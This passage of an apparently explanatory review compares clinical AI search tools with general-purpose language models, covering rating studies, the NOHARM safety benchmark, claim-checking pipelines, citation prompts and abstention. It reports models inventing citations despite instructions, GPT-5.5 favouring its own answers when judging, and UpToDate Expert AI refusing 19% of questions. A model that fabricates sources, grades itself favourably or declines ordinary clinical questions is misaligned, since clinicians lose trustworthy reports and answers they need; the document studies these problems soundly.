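| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
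| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, OpenEvidence answered only three fewer questions correctly than Claude, but the gap on HealthBench was much larger. On real questions, all twelve physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the two clinical tools, which did about as well as Google's free summary.

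The physicians agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20, not far above chance. Their scores were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time, but that is likely on a four-point scale when the averages are all above 3.

The physicians could also flag an answer as harmful or as containing a hallucination. The systems didn't differ significantly on either measure (P = 0.55 for harm and 0.42 for hallucination), but if such flags were rare, 100 questions would be too few to reveal a real difference. The study therefore gives no good evidence that either group of products was safer.

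OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The physicians' comments on low-scoring answers only partly support this. Physicians mentioned factual errors about as often for OpenEvidence (four times) as for GPT-5.2 and Claude (three each), but they said OpenEvidence omitted safety-critical information 12 times, and each general-purpose model two to four times. These counts are only a rough guide because comments were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards.

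UpToDate's low average may instead come from its refusals to answer. It refused 19% of the questions, while the three general-purpose models and OpenEvidence refused 1% to 3%. If the physicians gave every refusal a score of 1, the answers UpToDate did write would average 3.68, as good as the general-purpose models. If they gave every refusal a 2, those answers would average 3.44.

### What the comparison can't show about retrieval

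The general-purpose models could search the web in all runs, according to the methods section as quoted in the *Peer Review File*. The study therefore compared two specialised search products with three general-purpose models that could also retrieve documents.

This makes the study useful to a hospital choosing between products, but it can't show whether retrieval helps. The products differ in their language models, the documents they search, their hidden instructions and the format of their answers, any of which could explain the gap.

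### The objections

MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the models may have seen their questions and answers in training. A reviewer also objected that OpenAI created HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and another OpenAI model scored highest. The researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also added the 100 private questions, which no model could have seen, and now treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence. These changes largely resolve the objection for the private questions, but not for HealthBench, because the panel used the same three models that the study tested.

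*Unequal access.* The researchers queried the general-purpose models through programming interfaces (APIs), with fixed settings, but typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand. When critics objected to this difference, the researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public API and that a product's formatting is part of what clinicians use. In a later study, the NOHARM safety benchmark's researchers tested products both ways, and manual testing gave lower scores every time. This gives the objection some support, although the two sets of tests took place on different dates.

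Timing also favoured the general-purpose models on the public benchmarks. The researchers tested the clinical tools on those questions between September and November 2025, but didn't test the general-purpose models on them until February 2026. All the systems answered the real questions in February.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract a paper and apologize, alleging "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". OpenEvidence said that the researchers had asked for access to its API to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the journal and their institution required.

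Even if OpenEvidence's account is accurate, it wouldn't explain why twelve physicians preferred the general-purpose models without knowing which system wrote each answer. Such an interest could more easily affect the choice of questions, which came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT model and may have asked it the kinds of question it handles well. UpToDate complained that others couldn't reproduce the test. The researchers have released their scoring guide and sample questions, but not the full set of questions.

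### A company-supported study with the opposite result

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, collected ratings of answers to 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search enabled. 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which systems had written them.

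The main measure is

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that wins 50% of its comparisons, ties 30% and loses 20% has a win difference of +30 points. The table shows the results when physicians saw the text of each answer without its citations.

| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
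| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence led on all five criteria. Its largest lead was on the quality of its sources, even though these physicians couldn't see the citations. Some answers name a guideline in the text, which may have raised this rating. Physicians who like an answer overall may also rate it higher on qualities that are hard to judge.

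Ties were common. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to Claude in 38.1% of comparisons, and the rest were ties or wins for Claude. Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, which probably contributed to its low scores. OpenEvidence still had a positive win difference for accuracy (+17.2) when its answer was shorter.

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. None of the authors works for the company, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. But one of them, Anupam Jena, also led the *JAMA* usage study, which had OpenEvidence employees as co-authors. The company emailed 12,000 physicians and only 1.8% responded, so those who took part may not be typical. Physicians with an OpenEvidence account favoured it more on accuracy (+33.8) than those without one (+22.6),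 but both groups preferred it.

### Why the two studies disagree

In each study, the better answers came from the type of product whose users had supplied the questions. Clinicians may use OpenEvidence to look up evidence and a GPT service for other tasks, and developers tune their products to what users ask. Feng and colleagues also point out that they used more physicians, matched them to questions by specialty and had them compare two answers directly.

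The studies also disagree about HealthBench, so the source of the questions can't fully explain their different results. OpenEvidence trailed far behind when a panel of models scored each HealthBench answer against fixed criteria. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare pairs of answers, OpenEvidence came first, with a win difference of +14.1 for accuracy. The studies used different samples of HealthBench, and OpenEvidence may have improved between September 2025 and June 2026. Feng and colleagues also queried it through an API instead of its website.

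The choice of judge may matter too. Feng and colleagues had the three general-purpose models repeat the physicians' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the physicians'. Combining the three models' votes gave a correlation of −0.07, so a panel of models isn't necessarily a good substitute for physicians. However, the models usually agreed with the physicians about which system was best.

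Both studies are dated, since the companies have released newer models. In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that its Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA, the first perfect score on the test, and introduced three new models for clinicians, according to Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. OpenEvidence had earlier criticised Vishwanath and colleagues for using MedQA because of possible contamination, a concern that also applies to Darwin's score.

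### NOHARM and the risk of leaving something out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) based its cases on written requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, rather than on cases from either product's users. The benchmark has 100 cases in ten specialties, plus ten variants of each with changes that shouldn't affect the advice.

For every case, three physicians rated a list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. They used a scale from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). A system can therefore make two kinds of error: recommending a harmful action or omitting a needed one. Software matches the system's plan to the list and calculates

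F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the system recommended. Both give mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case needs two actions, and omitting the first would be a severe error while omitting the second would be a mild one. A plan with only the second action has a precision of 100% but a recall of 4% (1/25), so its F1 is about 8%. A plan with only the first has an F1 of about 98%.

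In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent a reaction. The researchers use Gemini's plan as their example of a weaker response.

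In the first version of NOHARM, from December 2025, specialised tools had no clear safety advantage. PPC Land reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases and AMBOSS LiSA, a clinical search tool, made 11.9. A reviewer of the *Nature Medicine* paper noted that a specialised tool beat the best general-purpose model on that version by a very narrow margin.

The July 2026 revision has a clearer result. It compares 20 general-purpose and medical language models with four clinical tools that use retrieval: AMBOSS, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health. The four tools had the lowest rates of severe error, with no statistically significant differences among them. Across all systems, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions.

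All three of the largest companies have advertised the result. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, put Doximity ahead, and AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) put AMBOSS first. The four tools did not differ significantly, so neither company has good grounds to claim that its tool is safer than the other three. OpenEvidence (2026) reported that physicians in the study had chosen it over all other AI chatbots combined. That finding is about which tool they used when free to choose, not the quality of its answers.

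NOHARM provides stronger evidence than the other two comparisons that specialised tools can outperform general-purpose models, because its cases came from an independent source. Its grading software also runs on Gemini models, so any bias in grading might be expected to favour general-purpose models. The researchers received funding from public bodies, including the National Institutes of Health, and from private foundations. Several have consulted for Google, but none declares a financial tie to the makers of the four tools.

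The result doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. When the researchers added an instruction to give complete recommendations, general-purpose models improved and the clinical tools got worse. The researchers suggest that the clinical tools already contain carefully written instructions of this kind. The tools kept their lead under every prompt, but their underlying models and other parts of their design could also have contributed to it. The benchmark also doesn't assess citations.

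The absolute error rates may also be too high, because the software often counts an action as missing when the plan implies it without stating it. The rates may not apply to emergencies or simple questions, because the clinical cases were mostly puzzling outpatient problems.

### Real references with wrong conclusions

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, found that OpenEvidence avoided invented references. It did best on structured questions that guidelines answer and was less consistent on complex cases. It also sometimes misinterpreted a source it had cited correctly. The editorial published with the *JAMA* usage study warns of the same risk, according to Iamedicale. The review describes the evidence as thin, partly because the studies are small or cover narrow fields and the company keeps changing the product.

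### Do clinicians make better decisions?

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 American physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two using conventional resources without AI, two using a chat window with GPT-5.4, and two using any resource they liked, including clinical tools such as OpenEvidence.

The physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but even with AI they scored below the leading models working alone. When they used the chat window, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more didn't score higher. They left out many appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model.

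They should not necessarily have followed every suggestion, though. The experts who rated the actions considered medical benefit and harm but not cost, so the benchmark gives little reason to leave out a test of small value. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who told Spichak that OpenEvidence gives him better answers than general-purpose models, said that following all its recommendations for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources".

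The study offers only weak evidence about retrieval tools. The dedicated AI condition used GPT-5.4, and physicians in the free-choice condition picked their own tools. Some of those tools were associated with higher scores, but stronger physicians may have chosen different tools from weaker ones. The study also scored written plans for reconstructed cases, not decisions about patients in the physicians' care.

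There is less evidence from clinical practice. In the systematic review, OpenEvidence often reinforced the decision a clinician had already made instead of changing it. That could reassure a clinician whose decision was right, but it could also make a wrong decision harder to reconsider. Veeva, a clinical trial database, lists a study in which experts are due to rate the outputs of OpenEvidence and other models and identify safety problems. This would again measure the answers more than what happens to patients.

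None of these studies shows that patients do better when their clinicians use a retrieval tool. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher interviewed by Spichak, doesn't think there is enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Adam Rodman, a senior author of NOHARM, sees OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference works and doesn't think anyone expects a reference work to affect outcomes by itself. He uses OpenEvidence for simple questions, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

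A trial of patient outcomes would have to be large because serious errors are fairly rare. Suppose 2% of patients suffer a serious treatment error and a tool reduces this to 1.5%. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients. Over 700,000 clinicians use OpenEvidence each month, so recruiting enough patients should be feasible, but it may be hard to find clinicians for the comparison group who agree to work without such tools.

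## Can checking the answer, or declining to give one, remove the remaining errors?

Working links and verbatim quotes help a reader check an answer, but software can also check it before anyone reads it and correct what it finds. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that does this one statement at a time, in five steps:

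1. The model writes an answer from retrieved passages, as in ordinary RAG.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, the smallest statements that make sense on their own.
3. The software retrieves seven new passages for each fact, and the model judges the fact true or false.
4. The model rewrites every fact it judged false and checks it again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the full answer with the corrected facts.

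Suppose the first search for the apixaban patient found only passage B, which gives the usual dose, and the model recommended 5 mg twice daily. That recommendation agrees with passage B, but step 3 uses it as the query for a new search, which may find passage A and its criteria for the lower dose. In the study, retrieving new passages for each fact gave better results than reusing the original ones.

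Splitting the answer can also cause errors. If "2.5 mg twice daily, because the patient meets two of the three criteria" becomes "the dose of apixaban is 2.5 mg twice daily", passage B contradicts the shortened claim, and the model may replace a correct dose with a wrong one.

### Why half the flags can be wrong

Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are unsupported, and that a checker catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It catches eight errors, misses two and flags nine sound claims, so only 8 of its 17 flags (47%) are right. In general,

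share of flags that are right = p · r / (p · r + (1 − p) · f)

where p is the share of claims that are unsupported, r is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of sound claims that it flags. The table applies the same checker to writers of different quality.

| Unsupported claims per 100 | Caught | Missed | Sound claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
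| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 9.8 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 47% |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 6 | 84% |

The better the writer, the more of the checker's flags are false alarms.

If the software deletes all 17 flagged claims in the middle case, two of the remaining 83 are unsupported, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. If errors are independent, the chance that a ten-claim answer contains at least one unsupported claim falls from 65% to about 22%. But the software also deletes nine sound claims, and one of them could be a warning the patient needed. Rewriting the flagged claims instead keeps the content but can turn a sound claim into a false one.

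### An audit of 606 flags

Most evaluations assume that the checker is right when it flags a claim. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested that assumption in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim against guideline passages, and the system rewrote the claims it rejected. The researchers ran this three times with each of four search settings and reviewed every claim the checker rejected on its first pass.

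| Reviewers' verdict | Flags |
|---|---|
| Real error | 284 |
| Checker's mistake | 235 |
| Difference between sources | 50 |
| Difference between guideline versions | 37 |

Real errors made up 47% of the flags, the same share as in the invented example, but the checker caught far fewer of them. A single run found 36% to 41% of the real errors, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. If each run independently found 38%, three would find about 76% (1 − 0.62³ ≈ 0.76), so many of the misses seem to be due to chance. Repeating the check should help, but it takes more computation and probably adds false alarms.

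The final answers still contained 76 claims that the checker rejected. Of these, 27 were sound. Of the other 49, rewriting had introduced 17.

Masimov and colleagues report that the system cut genuine errors in the final answers roughly tenfold, to 1.7%. This figure seems to leave out errors that the checker never flagged, so the true remaining rate is probably higher. When a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, the estimated error rate among accepted claims was 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The checker was an older and smaller model than the writer, so a stronger one might do better.

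### Results on cancer questions

In the atomic fact-checking study, people reviewed 215 answers by GPT-4o, which also did the fact-checking. The researchers used the first set of questions to choose their prompts.

| Questions | False facts caught | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, for development (50) | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
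| Prostate and breast cancer (60) | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real tumour-board cases (40) | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology (65) | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The checker caught about half of the false facts in the three sets not used for development. The largest gain was on real cases that a hospital's cancer specialists had discussed, where the guidelines contained no ready-made answer. But only one medically trained researcher, working under supervision, rated those answers, while four physicians independently rated the second set.

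The hallucination detection rate of up to 80% reported in the abstract comes from MedGemma 27B on the development questions. GPT-4o caught between 0% and 50% of hallucinations, depending on the set. At most 2% of GPT-4o's facts were hallucinations, so each of its detection rates is based on only a few cases.

Adding four worked examples to the prompts raised the share of false facts caught from 44% to 78% but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 95% to 61%. The researchers accepted more false alarms because the rewriting step could dismiss them. GPT-4o's rewriting did so on the development set, and no wrongly flagged fact became false. MedGemma's rewriting made 44% of its wrongly flagged facts false and failed to fix 9% of the real errors it caught. At those rates, the ten errors in the invented example would fall to about seven instead of two.

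The atomic fact-checking study also tested 16 models on AMEGA, a benchmark of 20 patient cases with 1,337 scoring criteria based on guidelines. Checking improved every model's score, and smaller models tended to gain more. For some models, the researchers also tried self-refine, a simpler method in which the model criticises its whole answer and revises it.

| Model | Score before | Gain from fact-checking | Gain from self-refine |
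|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Fact-checking was significantly better for the two smallest models in the table, and self-refine was significantly better for GPT-4o. This may be because the benchmark rewards complete answers. A model reviewing its whole answer can notice that something is missing, while a fact check covers only what the answer contains. Gemini may have scored low because the researchers had tuned the prompts for GPT models.

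Self-criticism doesn't help every model. In *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026), five open models answered questions about hospital records, reviewed their own answers and revised those in which they found an error. Accuracy improved significantly for three of the five.

### Small models trained to check

Fact-checking and rewriting used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer. A small model trained only to compare claims with sources would reduce the computation needed.

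In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two such models, each with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote two claims for each of a million PubMed abstracts, one that the abstract supported and one that it refuted. A search engine paired the claims with related articles, and a panel of three language models voted on how far each article supported or contradicted the claim, on a scale from −2 to +2. This produced 1.5 million training examples. In a sample of 100, the panel's label matched the consensus of three human annotators 74 times, more often than any single annotator's label did.

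The researchers tested the models on 14,274 pairs of claims and articles from five existing datasets. Training raised the models' average accuracy from about 51% to 73%, while much larger models, including GPT-5, scored 72% to 74%. The true accuracy of all these models may be higher, because two annotators who reviewed 200 of Med-V1's apparent mistakes found that in 139 the verdict was defensible or the claim itself was faulty. In most of the real mistakes, the model read the evidence correctly but drew a conclusion that contradicted it.

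Jin and colleagues then ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 cited statements from 6,152 clinical guidelines. It flagged 5% of the statements as contradicted by the cited article. Annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32. In one, a guideline said that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit. Even if only a third of its flags are correct, a checker is useful for choosing which citations an expert should read, but much less useful if software automatically rewrites every flagged statement.

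Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026), in *VerifAI*, built a checker into a search engine for PubMed abstracts. They trained it on about 1,000 pairs of scientific claims and abstracts. It correctly classified 89% of 122 other pairs from the same dataset as "support", "contradict" or "no evidence", compared with 80% to 81% for three GPT-4 models. But on claims about COVID-19 from another dataset, a version with slightly more training data scored 52% and detected 27% of the contradictions.

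The checker often misses contradictions that the source doesn't state outright. One test claim was that the most common side effects of semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug, are cardiovascular. According to the abstract, they are gastrointestinal, but the checker returned "no evidence" rather than a contradiction. It can also mistake shared vocabulary for agreement. It labelled four of the 27 contradictions in the first dataset as support.

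VerifAI shows supported sentences in green and contradicted ones in red. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) is the randomised trial mentioned earlier, in which linking single claims to guidelines increased clinicians' trust. Several of its researchers also worked on the separate atomic fact-checking study. But Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report that physicians' accuracy can rise even as some rely on wrong advice. Wrongly showing a contradicted sentence in green could also lead to false reliance.

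### Prompts that demand a citation

An even simpler approach is to tell the model to cite a source for every claim. *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems* (Pawlik and Deniziak, 2026) tested this on six open models of 8 to 35 billion parameters, using 500 licensing-exam questions and five textbook passages per question. Even with the citation prompt, the study's software classified 87% to 88% of the sentences written by Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as unsupported.

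That figure exaggerates the problem. The software compared short sequences of letters in each sentence with those in the passages, so it could fail a correct paraphrase and would probably pass a copied sentence with "not" added. But the researchers also found real failures, in which models answered from memory or made up citations despite the instruction.

Asking for step-by-step clinical reasoning lowered accuracy for all six models and raised the share of unsupported sentences to between 95% and 98%. Longer answers had more unsupported sentences, with a correlation of 0.81 across combinations of model and prompt. Pawlik and Deniziak suggest using unusual length as a warning sign, although reasoning naturally contains sentences that appear in no textbook.

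The citation format also affects how often cited papers support a model's claims. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions using seven citation formats, then checked the claims with Med-V1. When the models cited PubMed numbers, every number led to a real paper, but the papers did not support 96% of GPT-4o's claims and 86% of GPT-5's. With ordinary reference styles, such as Vancouver or APA, the figures were 43% to 56%, counting only references that matched a paper in PubMed. GPT-5 wrote between 19 and 36 claims per answer, compared with about 10 from human experts, but on average its sources supported at most eight of them.

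### Errors that a claim check can't see

A claim check compares an answer with a source, so it repeats the source's mistakes, such as the altered olanzapine dose. Med-V1 doesn't assess a study's design or risk of bias, and it was trained on abstracts, which may leave out the detail that settles the question.

A checker can also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. In the atomic fact-checking study, the same model did both jobs. Suppose a second checker, as good as the one in the invented example, reviews the same 100 claims. If its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, the two together catch 9.6 of the ten errors on average, but they also flag about 17 sound claims instead of nine. If it misses exactly the same errors, it catches nothing new and may still add false alarms. Masimov and colleagues had a second model repeat 906 of their checker's verdicts, and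 the two agreed on only 74%. That figure doesn't show how many real errors both models would miss.

Checking the claims in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. In one Med-HEAL example, a model is asked which drugs a patient was prescribed on leaving hospital. It lists metoprolol and lisinopril, but the record also lists warfarin and atorvastatin. Both drugs in the answer are correct, so a claim check would pass it even though it omits warfarin, an anticoagulant. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 348 wrong answers about hospital records, and it identified incomplete reasoning in 82% and fabricated sources in 5%. Omissions also made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark.

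Good sources don't prevent omissions either. When Košprdić and colleagues gave VerifAI abstracts that experts had selected, only half of its answers contained everything in the experts' answers, compared with 38% when it used abstracts from its own search. To detect an omission, a checker needs a list of what the answer should contain. Kim and colleagues had such lists for their 200 questions, but no one has written one for a clinician's new question.

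### When the passages don't contain the answer

A system can also decline to answer, but to do this well it has to detect when the evidence is inadequate. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient for a question if they contain enough information for a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

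A model can apply the definition without knowing the right answer, because the definition doesn't require the plausible answer to be correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

The researchers then tested models from 2024 on three sets of general questions. When the passages were insufficient, the models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Retrieval also made them abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is desirable, since the passages often supplied the answer.

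Newer models may behave differently, but those that Mo and colleagues tested on altered trial reports showed a similar reluctance to answer "uncertain".

Refusing whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many correct answers. The best models in the study by Joren and colleagues were right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient passages, because they had learned the answer in training, guessed correctly or used the passages to fill a gap in what they had learned. The researchers therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from two signals, whether the passages were sufficient and the language model's stated confidence. The system declines to answer when the predicted risk of error is too high. This raised accuracy on the questions it answered by up to 10% compared with using confidence alone, although one model did not improve on one dataset.

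A model that declines some questions can be more accurate on the rest, but it answers fewer. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the passages are sufficient for 60, and the model gets 54 of those right, along with 16 of the other 40. Ten of those 16 are among the 15 answers it is most confident about.

| Policy | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
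| Answer only if the passages are sufficient | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| Also answer the 15 confident cases | 75 | 64 | 11 | 85% |

The best policy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, and a refusal does neither, the system should answer only when

probability of being right > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the threshold is 50%, and the third policy scores highest (64 − 11 = 53). With c = 4, the threshold is 80%, and the second policy scores highest (54 − 4 · 6 = 30).

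A clinician who gets no answer may turn to a less reliable tool or rely on memory, and a system that often refuses to answer will lose users. Frequent refusals may explain UpToDate Expert AI's low ratings in the *Nature Medicine* comparison.

Joren and colleagues suggest that a system that finds its evidence insufficient could search again instead of refusing. Active retrieval would then depend on the evidence rather than on the model's confidence. But this would probably not help the apixaban patient if the search had found only passage B. A usual dose of 5 mg is a plausible answer, so the system would have no reason to refuse or to look for the exception.
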